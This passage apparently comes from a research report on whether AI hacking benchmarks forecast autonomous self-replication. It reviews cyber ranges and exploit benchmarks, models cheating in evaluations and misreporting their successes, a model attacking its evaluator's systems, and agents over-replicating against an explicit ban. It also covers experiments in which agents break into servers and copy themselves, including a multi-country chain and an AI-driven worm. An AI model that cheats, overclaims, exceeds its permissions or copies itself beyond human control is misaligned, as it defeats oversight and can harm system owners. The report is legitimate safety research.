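A target's replies can also mislead the agent. *ATOBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of this by putting a program between the agent and a deliberately vulnerable online shop. In half the runs, the program altered certain replies to hide evidence of a flaw, but the flaw remained, along with at least one other way to confirm it. The researchers ran five models on three kinds of flaw, in 225 matched pairs of runs, and counted how often the agent correctly reported the flaw with supporting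 evidence.

| Evidence that the researchers altered | Success with true replies | Success with altered replies |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns a shopping basket | 45.3% | 40.0% |
| Contents of a login token | 84.0% | 58.7% |
| Direct proof that an attack on the database had worked | 44.0% | 0.0% |

With the database flaw, agents that received false replies took a median of 14 extra actions, many of them repeats, and none of the five models recovered the proof. Doubling the time limit in a smaller set of runs did not help. An agent with the source code could have seen that the flaw was there and concluded that something was wrong with the replies. Few real servers send false replies, but some defenders set up decoys to mislead intruders, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that these would affect success rates outside the laboratory. Exploitation scores from targets that reply truthfully will therefore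 tend to overstate how easily an agent could spread through a network that contains decoys.

The cleanest way to measure the value of source code would be to run the same agents on the same targets with and without it:

access gap = success rate with source code − success rate without it

None of the studies above compared exploitation with and without source code. ExploitGym lets researchers withhold the description or the triggering input, but Wang and colleagues report no such comparison. The nearest equivalent is Fang and colleagues' early experiment with GPT-4, which withheld descriptions rather than code.

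Comparing scores across benchmarks doesn't show how much access to source code helps. The best model solved 17% of ExploitGym's tasks with the source code, while the best model in the 19-model study got into 69% of servers without it. But ExploitGym's V8 and kernel flaws are much harder to exploit, and the agents attacking them had no collection of ready-made exploits. Until someone measures the effect of source access, forecasters would do better to track source-available and black-box scores separately than to convert one into the other. That effect may also be shrinking as models get better at inferring how a program works from its behaviour. If it became small, forecasters could use the more plentiful source-available scores in place of black-box ones.

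### Whether agents earned their scores

An agent's own report is a poor basis for any of these scores. In the 360 runs that Yu and colleagues audited, the systems claimed 132 successes, but the researchers could confirm only 69. Peng and colleagues found that 8 of the 13 specialised systems submitted a made-up flag on at least one challenge.

Automatic flag checking can credit an agent that obtained a genuine flag without solving the challenge. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao et al., 2026) examined the records of 1,435 attempts by six models on 240 capture-the-flag challenges. Two AI judges traced where each flag first appeared and whether the agent had carried out an attack beforehand, and human experts reviewed a sample and the unclear cases. Of the 1,056 recovered flags, 72.9% followed a real attack, and another 10.9% came from reasoning that the human experts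 confirmed. The remaining 16.2% had neither an attack nor confirmed reasoning behind them, mostly because the challenge had left the flag exposed. The agent remembered or looked up the answer in only 17 cases.

Counting only flags that followed a real attack lowered every model's score by 17 to 23 percentage points. It also changed the models' ranking, so a forecaster can't ignore the loss as a uniform drop. The correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.60 overall and close to zero on one of the four benchmarks. Cybench, which researchers used in 2025 to forecast agents' progress, had the largest share of unsupported flags, at 31%. Some of the differences between models that a forecaster might use as a signal could therefore come from badly built challenges.

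AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that all the models the institute examined tried to cheat in some of its cyber tests without being prompted, either by going outside the scope of the task or by doing something the rules prohibited. An AI monitor searched the records for these attempts and may have missed some, so the reported rates are minimums. AISI says that it reviews the records behind its published capability scores by hand and that, as far as it knows, no undetected cheating has inflated them. Other scores may be less reliable. CAISI, the US government's centre for AI testing, searched its past evaluations and found several cases in which models had cheated successfully on coding and cyber benchmarks.

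Cheating is a measurement problem, and for autonomy risk it is also evidence about propensity. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives cheating rates for five models, four of which also have scores on ExploitGym.

| Model | ExploitGym tasks solved, of 898 | AISI cyber runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 7.8% |
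| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 11.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 14.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 9.1% |

The fifth model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs. The best exploiter in the table had the lowest cheating rate, and AISI also found no clear trend with capability. AISI suspects that training details matter more. Four models are too few to establish much, but they don't support the idea that a rising exploitation score warns of a rising tendency to break rules.

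Most of these attempts were probably far less serious than an escape. In one more serious case, AISI had accidentally set an impossible task, and the model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage, though AISI believes it could have succeeded against weaker security. OpenAI's models got further in July 2026, when an ExploitGym run grew into an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

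## Cyber ranges and multi-step attacks

Breaking into one machine is only the first step in spreading through a network. Cyber ranges test whether an agent can navigate the network, use each success to reach the next, and keep going for hours.

### How evaluators build and score a range

Capture-the-flag tasks typically run on a handful of small Linux environments that can all connect to each other. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains why the institute wanted something closer to a company network. Its engineers set up virtual machines with different operating systems, put firewalls between parts of the network and add false leads. They also plant clues, such as a document on one machine that might reveal something about the layout elsewhere. The agent has to explore, backtrack and remember what it found hours earlier.

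AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates an attack on a company network with four sections and about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. AISI reports how many attempts reached the end, and also the average number of steps completed, which gives agents credit for partial progress.

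Completion rates are very sensitive to reliability at each step. If all 32 steps were equally hard and one failure ended the run, an agent would need a 96.3% chance of success at each step to finish 30% of its attempts. Raising that chance to 98.4% would double the completion rate to 60%. Real steps differ in difficulty and agents can retry them, but a small improvement in a model can still raise the completion rate sharply. The average number of steps completed usually changes more smoothly, so it is better suited to forecasting.

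Some evidence suggests that ranges measure an ability that shorter tasks miss. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5 on short cyber tasks, but on the range The Last Ones it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a weaker model than Opus 4.5. Another open-weight model, GLM-5.2, matched Opus 4.6 on the short tasks but only Opus 4.5 on the range. AISI treats the range comparison as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than short tasks.

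*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, supports the same conclusion. It compares GPT-6 Astra with the older GPT-5.6 Sol. On self-contained network attacks, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol 94%, which left little room to measure further improvement. The gap was much larger on scenarios with several stages, where GPT-6 Astra succeeded 59% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 27%.

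It is harder to say what that difference consists of. AISI points out that an agent may stall because it lacks the hacking skill for a particular step or because it cannot sustain a plan for that long. An inability to sustain a plan would probably also affect its ability to replicate by routes that involve no hacking, so a forecaster would want to know why the agent stalled, but can't tell from step counts alone.

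### Results on AISI's ranges

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports the first completion of The Last Ones, in April 2026. Mythos Preview finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished. Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which includes operational technology (the systems that control industrial equipment). It got stuck in the IT sections, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial systems.

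AISI then received a newer checkpoint of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10, although gentic.news had earlier reported 2 of 10.

Since then, AISI has built harder ranges. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the hardest of them, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no planted route for an attacker. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, but the two newer OpenAI models solved it in every run they completed.

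| Model | Range | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | Cooling Tower | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 (first reported as 2 of 10) |
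| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 finished runs |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Ten attempts are too few for fine comparisons. The 95% confidence interval is about 7% to 65% for 3 successes in 10 attempts, and 26% to 88% for 6 in 10. The two Mythos checkpoints might therefore differ much less in ability than in their scores on The Last Ones, though the newer one's success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely. GPT-5.5's change from 2 to 3 successes could easily be luck, but the gap on Zero Energy is far too large for luck to explain.

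*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the Zero Energy range. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC reviewed its design. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour that AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

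The completion rate on Zero Energy went from zero for one OpenAI model to 100% for its successors between consecutive tests. This gave forecasters no gradual warning and left the range saturated. Step counts for the failed runs might have shown GPT-5.6 Sol getting closer to completing it. Testing versions of a model during training could also help, since the two Mythos checkpoints suggest that skill can change considerably without a new model release.

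The result also needs some discounting because AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards and, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. There are also harder targets than Zero Energy. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra solved none of the challenges in its "Elite" category and could not successfully attack fully hardened targets.

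Open-weight models trail these results, but they matter more for replication because their weights are easy to get. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) reported that an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI had matched a leading Anthropic model from June on three new, better-secured ranges. Neither model completed the institute's hardest range.

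### Breaking in and spreading as separate skills

AISI's two older ranges start after the attacker has gained access to the network. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) separately measures breaking in and spreading through a network. The first track contains 110 flaws in 15 real web applications, chosen because an agent can find and exploit them from the outside. The second has eight simulated company networks with 156 internal machines, 113 of which are decoys that lead nowhere.

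In the basic version of both tracks, agents received only the address of a web application or of the network's entry point. Each system made three attempts. On the first track, a program checked whether a reported web flaw had a real effect. On the second, it looked for markers on the internal machines that proved the agent had taken control. Scores on the second track therefore include partial progress and are not comparable with AISI's completion rates. The tracks overlap somewhat, because the agent has to break into the entry machine before it can spread.

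| System | Success at breaking in through web applications | Success at spreading through networks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with Codex | 16.1% | 31.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code | 14.5% | 15.0% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max with Qwen Code | 12.4% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro with Claude Code | 8.2% | 12.2% |
| GLM-5.1 with Claude Code | 8.2% | 11.4% |
| Kimi 2.6 with Kimi Code | 3.0% | 5.7% |

The two tracks use different targets, so the higher scores for spreading don't mean that it is easier. The systems rank in almost the same order on both tracks, as one would expect if both skills depended on a common ability. But GPT-5.5 was barely ahead of Opus 4.7 at breaking in and more than twice as successful at spreading. Someone who had seen only the web scores would have missed most of that difference. With six systems and four different harnesses, it is hard to tell how much of this comes from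 the models, and the spreading score for Opus 4.7 leaves out 12 runs that the model stopped for safety reasons.

When the researchers told agents which web addresses were vulnerable, success rates rose by as much as 22 percentage points, so finding the flaw was evidently a large part of the problem. GPT-5.5 found 35% of flaws that lay two interactions away from the start page, such as logging in and opening a form, but 11% of those six interactions away. Yu and colleagues had found that agents rarely failed at locating the vulnerable program, but those agents had been told the flaw in advance. Exploration seems to be a much bigger obstacle in a real web application with many pages and no such hint.

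Inside the networks, agents wasted effort on machines with no exploitable weakness and failed to make use of what they had captured. In one failed task, agents took over a company's internal wiki but did not search it systematically for the passwords that would have let them continue. Detailed hints about weaknesses raised GPT-5.5's success rate at spreading only to 46.3%. Its results also varied a lot between attempts. Its basic score rose from 31.7% to 43.9% when a target counted as captured if any of three attempts succeeded.

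### How spending changes the score

AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt on The Last Ones and found that Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit. The institute expects that more tokens would have improved performance further. The completion rate of 3 out of 10 therefore applies to that token limit, and nobody knows at what limit performance would have stopped improving.

Older models gained little from extra tokens because they tended to lose track of their progress or fail to recover from mistakes. In work with Irregular, AISI found that recent models can make productive use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger. According to The Decoder, extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by testing an exploit, and helps little when feedback is missing or slow. A larger budget may therefore help less against a target that reveals little about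 why an attempt failed.

A forecaster should therefore treat an exploitation score as a function of the agent's token budget. Two models may score about the same on a small budget even if the newer one is far ahead on a large one. If an evaluator raises the budget between two tests, the change in score will reflect both better models and the larger budget. Holding the budget fixed avoids this, but a budget that was generous for last year's models may be too small to show what this year's can do. Publishing results at several budgets would let forecasters separate the effect of better models from the effect of larger budgets.

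Time limits have the same effect. Liu and colleagues stopped agents on AgentCyberRange after two hours. On Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, and Constantin gives median times of 15.4 hours for that model and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. A two-hour limit would have made all 12 of GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs fail. Low scores on AgentCyberRange are therefore weak evidence that an agent could not get through a network if it ran unattended for a weekend.

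Results also depend on the harness. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* describes a test by the consultancy Booz Allen in which Claude Sonnet 5 ranked 15th of 18 models. With a specialised attack harness, Sonnet 5 rivalled Mythos, which had been 67 points ahead. Peng and colleagues' comparison showed that specialised harnesses don't always help this much.

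The right budget for a forecast depends on the scenario. An agent running on a developer's own computers might have enormous computing power, at least until someone noticed. An escaped agent would have to find its own. Money might not be the main constraint, since AISI puts the cost of a 100-million-token run with Opus 4.6 at roughly $85, but a large model running on a single hijacked machine could be very slow.

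### What undefended networks leave out

AISI concludes from Mythos Preview's results on The Last Ones that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access. It does not extend this conclusion to well-defended networks. The range has no active defenders, and setting off alerts carries no penalty.

Starting inside the network is a serious limitation when testing whether an outside agent could break into a company. It matters less for an agent that already works there, because it begins with some access. AISI tested something close to this second case on a staging version of its own research platform, a defended cloud environment. Over two weeks, staff used several leading models to look for faulty settings and found one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. Because people directed the search, the exercise is weak evidence about autonomy, but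 it does suggest that models can help find weaknesses in the kind of platform on which researchers run AI agents.

Progress on cyber ranges without defenders may overstate progress against a company with a competent security team. Irregular's results suggest that models can get better at chaining attacks without getting much better at avoiding detection. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, success rose from 27% to 59% on multi-stage scenarios but only from 51% to 52% on evasion tasks.

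Some of the networks in AgentCyberRange had antivirus software, decoy services or an AI defender that reacted to suspicious behaviour. When antivirus software removed the attacking agents' tools, Liu and colleagues saw them adapt and quickly regain access. But the agents kept triggering decoys and leaving warnings in the logs. A human attacker with a day to steal data might accept that, but a replicating agent has to keep its copies running, so alerts that lead the owner to wipe a machine would do it much more harm.

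To measure the effect of defenders, evaluators need to run the same attacker on the same network with and without them. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) sets out such an experiment. Its attacking agent first compromised every machine in a set of static training networks. The researchers then compare attacks on other networks with and without AI defenders, which use increasingly sophisticated strategies. A drop in success would need careful interpretation because it would depend on the skill of both the attacker and the defenders, which will change as models improve.

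Zero Energy's stronger security controls made it more realistic, but Thesis9 notes that no security team was watching. More realistic tests also carry risks. In August 2026, AISI reported that agents with internet access had acted against real people during a cyber evaluation. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says that the institute has since tightened internet controls and introduced live monitoring. These changes are sensible, but they could make new scores harder to compare with old ones if agents lose tools they previously had.

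### How much of replication a range tests

An agent that spreads through other people's machines would need many of the skills that cyber ranges measure. It would have to map an unfamiliar network, find passwords, move between machines and gain administrator rights. It would also have to recover from dead ends over many hours, a skill that would help even an agent that rented its servers. A range score is therefore probably a better candidate for forecasting replication than a score from a single-flaw test, although ordinary tests of long tasks may provide some of the same information.

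Persistence gets much less attention. One of Liu and colleagues' eight networks tests it by restarting some machines during the task, so an agent must be able to regain access. This is a useful start, but regaining access after a restart is much easier than running undetected for weeks while administrators install updates and investigate odd behaviour.

None of these ranges tests whether an agent can obtain closely guarded weights, get a new copy running or pay for computing power. Full control of a network would make some of this easier, since an administrator can install almost anything. But an agent could complete all 32 steps on a network of ordinary office computers and still have no machine that can run a large model.

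Evaluators could close part of this gap by adding a server with suitable processors to a range and making a working copy of a model the final objective. For each run, they could then record both how far the agent got in the attack and whether it replicated. Over enough models, this would show whether better chaining of attack steps leads to more working copies, or whether agents take over the network and then fail to install the model.

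## Experiments that test replication directly

Researchers can test directly whether skill at breaking into a machine forecasts skill at setting up a model on it by requiring agents to do both. Air and colleagues at Palisade Research published such an experiment in May 2026. Earlier researchers had tested the components of replication separately or had given agents access to the target machine from the start.

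### Tests of the components

AISI's *RepliBench*, from April 2025, tested five models on 86 tasks in 20 families. In 15 of the 20 families, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. On the hardest version of each family, it reached that level in 9.

An agent can reach that level while failing most of the time. If attempts are independent, a 6.7% chance of success per attempt gives about a 50% chance of at least one success in ten (1 − (1 − 0.067)¹⁰ ≈ 0.5). If replication took four steps, one for each ability that AISI tests, an agent with a 6.7% chance at each would complete all four without a failure about once in 50,000 tries. This is not a realistic estimate, because an agent that can retry failed steps would do far better, but it shows how far an agent that "passes" most components may still be from replicating.

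AISI concluded that none of the five models posed a credible threat of self-replication, but that they were improving rapidly. The leading companies have since released much stronger models, so both these results and the later rise to 60% that Air and colleagues cite are out of date.

### Copying onto a machine the agent can already use

Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested replication without a break-in in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. They built 32 agents, nearly all from different open-weight models, and told each one to make a running copy of itself. Each agent received valid login details for a service that assigned it a new computing environment with a suitable graphics processor. It then had to move its weights and program files there, work out which software was missing, and start the model and the harness. A trial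 succeeded if the copy was running and answered a greeting.

Eleven of the 32 agents succeeded at least once in ten trials. The best two, built on Mistral Large and Qwen2.5-32B, succeeded in seven. A model with 14 billion parameters, which can run on a mid-range personal computer, succeeded in three. So by early 2025, fairly weak models could already replicate if someone else provided the access and the hardware.

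Success rose with general capability, as measured by LiveBench. The correlation between an agent's replication rate and its model's LiveBench score was 0.694, so the score accounts for about 48% of the variation in replication rates. No agent succeeded if its model scored below 39.

This gives forecasters a useful benchmark. Luo and colleagues found a correlation of 0.89 between LiveBench scores and success at breaking into servers. If general capability were the only link between breaking in and replicating, the correlation between those two skills would be the product of the two figures:

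0.89 × 0.694 ≈ 0.62

A forecaster could therefore find a correlation of 0.6 between exploitation and replication scores even if exploitation scores added nothing to a general test. The two studies used mostly different models, so 0.62 is only a rough guide, but an observed correlation would have to be clearly higher to suggest that exploitation scores add information beyond a general test.

Researchers have disagreed about how to read this early evidence. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies and called the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative" because the two that addressed it, RepliBench and Pan and colleagues' experiment, had conflicting results. The label describes the quality of the evidence, not how likely replication is. The review covers systems only up to mid-2025.

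The two results conflict less than they seem to, because AISI's models struggled with identity checks and with keeping a deployment running, tasks that Pan and colleagues' agents didn't face. The same model could easily do well in one study and badly in the other.

### Copying without instructions to do so

In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested how many copies an agent makes when nobody has told it to make any. They gave 21 models control of a cluster of machines like those companies use to run online services. In one scenario, the agent had to keep a service's response time below 50 milliseconds as traffic rose. Starting more copies of the service was a sensible solution, and the agent had the tools and permission to do it. They recorded how often it started more copies than the task required.

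Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4 both made copies in all ten of their trials, so a test of ability alone would have given them the same score. But Qwen2.5-72B made more copies than the task needed every time, 66 in total, while Claude Sonnet 4 made 20 and never made too many.

Restraint also depended on the situation. In a variant of the task, the researchers forbade agents to use the cluster's resources, which conflicted with the goal of keeping the service fast. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped making copies, and the share of trials in which OpenAI's o4-mini made any fell from 90% to 20%. Claude Sonnet 4, which had appeared careful earlier, made copies in every trial despite the ban.

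More than half of the models showed what Zhang and colleagues call a pronounced tendency toward uncontrolled replication. That description seems too strong for this scenario. An agent that starts six copies of a service when two would do wastes the company's money, but the copies stay inside the company's cluster, where an administrator can delete them. The study is better evidence of carelessness than of attempts to escape human control. The agents didn't need exploitation skill, because they already had all the access they needed.

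### Breaking in and replicating in the same runs

In Air and colleagues' main experiment, the agent attacked a web application built for the test with a single weakness. It had to find the weakness, gain root access (full administrator control of the machine) and then install a model that answered requests. The table excludes runs in which the agent refused the task. The last column gives the share of successful break-ins that led to a working replica.

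| Model | Runs | Root access | Working replica | Replicas per break-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 100% | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 100% | 16% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 97% | 81% | 83% |
| GPT-5 | 47 | 96% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 85 | 91% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36 | 94% | 33% | 35% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 64% | 19% | 30% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 25 | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 81% | 13% | 16% |
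| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 58% | 33% | 57% |

An agent in this experiment cannot replicate without first gaining root access, so its success rate is a product of two factors:

replica rate = root rate × completion rate after root

For Opus 4, this is 1.00 × 0.056 ≈ 0.06, and for Opus 4.6 it is 0.97 × 0.83 ≈ 0.81. The replica rate rose more than fourteenfold between the two models, entirely because of the second factor, since the root rate fell slightly. The second factor also explains the gain between the GPT models. GPT-5.4 broke in about as often as GPT-5, but 35% of its break-ins led to a working replica, compared with none of GPT-5's.

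Air and colleagues also recorded intermediate steps, which show what the Claude models got better at.

| Share of runs reaching each step | Opus 4 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root access | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Weights on the target | 22% | 86% | 97% |
| Model server started | 11% | 70% | 94% |
| Model answering requests | 6% | 16% | 81% |

Opus 4 usually failed to get the weights onto the target. Opus 4.5 usually managed that and started the server, but the installed model rarely responded. Opus 4.6 solved most of the remaining problems. Anyone installing a large model might run into these engineering problems.

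The final replica rate rose only from 6% to 16% between the first two models before jumping, but the intermediate steps show that much of the improvement had already happened by Opus 4.5. In this setting, partial progress on copying would have been a much better signal of future replication than success at breaking in.

A forecaster using break-in scores would have misjudged which of two Qwen models was more likely to replicate. Qwen3.6-35B gained root access in 81% of runs and Qwen3.6-27B in only 58%, but Qwen3.6-27B produced working replicas two and a half times as often.

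### Why the break-in score predicts so little here

A rank correlation compares the order of the models on two measures. It is 1 if the orders match, −1 if one reverses the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. The rank correlation between root access and working replicas across the ten models is about 0.1, which is remarkably low given that breaking in is a required step in the experiment.

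The figure is low mainly because the target was too easy. All six Claude and GPT models got root access in at least 91% of runs, so one or two unlucky runs could change their order. Opus 4 is tied for first place, while Opus 4.6 is third because it failed once in 36 runs, which is not good evidence that Opus 4 is the better hacker. A target this easy reveals little about which models would succeed at a much harder task, even if hacking skill matters a great deal for that task.

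The experiment therefore doesn't rule out that harder exploitation tests would be informative. If the target had been one that Opus 4 could enter 20% of the time and Opus 4.6 could enter 70% of the time, the break-in score might have tracked the replica rate quite well. With only ten models, the approximate 95% interval for the rank correlation is also wide, from −0.6 to 0.7, so the relationship could be fairly strong.

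It is unclear whether a harder test would predict replication better. Two studies from earlier sections tested pairs of the same models on more demanding targets, with conflicting results. In Luo and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.5 got into many more servers than GPT-5.1, which matches the order of their replica rates (16% and 0%). On ExploitGym, GPT-5.4 solved 54 tasks and Opus 4.6 solved 15, although Opus 4.6 replicated far more often (81% against 33%). ExploitGym separates these two models clearly, but it mostly tests the ability to turn a known flaw into a working attack on complex software, which has little in common with installing a model server.

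### How far the replication rates can be trusted

The gap in replica rate between Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 is too large to be luck, with approximate 95% intervals of 2–18% and 65–90%. Smaller differences are less certain. Air and colleagues emphasise that Qwen3.6-27B matched GPT-5.4 at 33%, but their intervals are about 22–47% and 20–50%, so either model could be well ahead of the other.

A further problem with comparing the Qwen models to the others is that their agents worked differently. The Claude and GPT agents did the whole job in one session, while the Qwen agents had to hand over to a second agent after breaking in, which did the copying in a fresh session. Qwen3.5-122B started a second agent in only 15 of its 30 runs with root access. Runs that failed after the handover usually did so because the agent ran out of context or a file transfer took too long. Air and colleagues attribute these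 failures to the set-up rather than to a lack of ability, so better harnesses might raise the Qwen models' completion rates considerably without any change to the models.

The Claude and GPT agents also had an easier task because they installed Qwen3.5-122B instead of having to obtain their own weights. Opus 4.6 scored 81%, but its copies would be less capable than the original by Air and colleagues' own results, because they would run Qwen3.5-122B, which replicated in 19% of attempts.

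Excluding refusals is reasonable in a test of ability, but it removes a lot of data for some models. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs and Qwen3.5-122B in 77 of 124. If refusals count as failures, the replica rate is 72% for Opus 4.6, 15% for GPT-5.4 and 7% for Qwen3.5-122B. Those rates also can't be used to forecast what an uninstructed agent would do, because a model that refuses an instruction to attack a server has not been left to decide for itself whether to replicate.

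The targets were also much simpler than real ones. They had no web application firewall, no intrusion detection and no limit on how fast an agent could send requests. A successful break-in also exposed login details for the whole machine, whereas a real attacker would usually need further steps to get from the web application to the operating system. Real targets would therefore lower the first factor, perhaps drastically for some models, and differences in exploitation skill would then matter more. Every target also had suitable graphics processors.

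### From one copy to the next

A single replica on a server is a limited problem, so the concern about spread depends on whether that replica can make further replicas. Air and colleagues tested this by using successful copies as the attackers in the next round, with a different weakness in each round.

| Qwen3.5-122B, refusals excluded | Root access | Working replica |
|---|---|---|
| Original attacking the first target | 64% | 19% |
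| Copy attacking the second target | 94% | 9% |
| Copy of a copy attacking the third target | 96% | 6% |

With each round, the model broke in more often but replicated less often. The later targets were apparently easier to enter, yet the share of break-ins that led to a working replica fell from 30% in the first round to 9% and then 7%. One possible reason is that each new attacker ran on a set-up built by an earlier agent, including any faults that agent had left, so copying errors could accumulate from one generation to the next. Air and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the different targets may account for some of the decline.

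Low success rates don't necessarily prevent spread, because an agent can try again elsewhere. The number of copies grows if each copy makes more than one further copy on average:

further copies per copy = attempts per copy × success rate per attempt

Each copy needs about 12 attempts at a 9% success rate, but only two at 81%. A successful replication took 30 to 60 minutes, so if failed attempts take as long, 12 attempts take 6 to 12 hours. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for a company to detect an intrusion. On these figures, a weak replicator could spread through a large supply of undefended, well-equipped servers, so the number of such servers it could reach matters more than whether its success rate is 9% or 19%.

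Air and colleagues also ran one chain without restarting the agents between rounds. Starting from a single instruction, Qwen3.6-27B moved from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, before the researchers stopped it. The run shows that an unattended chain is possible on machines prepared for the purpose, but one run isn't enough to estimate a success rate. In a separate variant where the agents started the next round themselves, Qwen3.5-122B produced a working replica in 2 of 32 runs and Qwen3.6-35B in 1 of 16.

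### A worm with ready-made copying tools

In Air and colleagues' experiment, most models could break in, and copying was the hard part. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), breaking in was the harder part. The researchers built a worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine, and used an open-weight model from 2025 to choose its attacks. They released it in 15 separate runs on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, which included servers, workstations and simulated smart devices. Each run lasted seven days without human help. The researchers withheld operational details from the paper and left out features that would have helped the worm hide.

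The worm correctly identified a machine's weakness in 82% of attempts and gained administrator control in 44%. After a week, it had taken control of 23.1 machines on average and had copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 62% of the network. It could spread this far with a 44% success rate because different copies kept retrying the difficult machines. The longest line of descent ran to seven generations.

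The worm copied itself to about 88% of the machines it took over. Only Opus 4.6 came close to this rate in Air and colleagues' tests, yet Guan and colleagues used a smaller, older model. The difference comes largely from the harness. Guan and colleagues' agent had kept making errors when it tried to install itself, so they gave it ready-made installation tools and left it to deal with whatever went wrong.

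This changes how useful an exploitation score is. With the completion rate held constant:

gain in replica rate = gain in break-in rate × completion rate after break-in

If an agent's break-in rate rises by 10 percentage points, its replica rate rises by about 0.6 points at Opus 4's completion rate of 6%, and by about 8.8 points at the worm's rate of 88%. Exploitation skill therefore matters much more to replication once agents are good at copying themselves or someone has automated that step. As models improve at installing software, exploitation scores on realistic targets should become better predictors of replication. This could happen suddenly if someone published good copying tools.

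The 88% needs a qualification, because in the main runs a copy counted once the worm's own program was running on the new machine, whether or not that machine had a model. To save hardware, Guan and colleagues ran the model for all the copies on a shared pool of processors. Only 5 of the 33 machines were set up to represent hosts with graphics processors. A copy on any of the other 28 would have to send its questions to a model elsewhere. Under this report's definition of replication, most of the counted copies would be incomplete.

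The researchers tested full replication separately, on machines with real graphics processors. The worm copied itself, got the model running and started the new agent in 22 of 32 attempts (69%). That is still high for a model that fits on one processor. It is also the better figure to compare with Air and colleagues' completion rates, although the tools make the comparison uneven.

The network was also unusually easy to attack. Every machine had at least one flaw, and none had antivirus software, intrusion detection or an active firewall. In a well-run company, the worm would have to find the few vulnerable machines among many secure ones, and it might set off alarms while searching. Its skill at finding and exploiting flaws would then limit its spread more than it did here. The worm did show some ability to exploit unfamiliar flaws. On three machines with flaws that became public only after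 the model's training, it gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts, with the help of published information about those flaws.

### Small models on cheap devices

The need for expensive processors has so far been one of the main obstacles to replication outside the laboratory. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) argue that this obstacle may not last. Their research for Anthropic, published in October, looked at whether small models could spread across smart ovens, television boxes and similar devices.

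Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, describes the main experiments. In one, the researchers split a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 television boxes that cost about $55 each. No single box had enough memory for the model, but together they could run it slowly. In another, they placed a worm on one of eight cloud computers set up to behave like Android devices and told it to spread to the others and get a model working on each. GLM-5.2, a fairly large open-weight model, reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Smaller models could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them, as models also did in RepliBench and on exploit chains.

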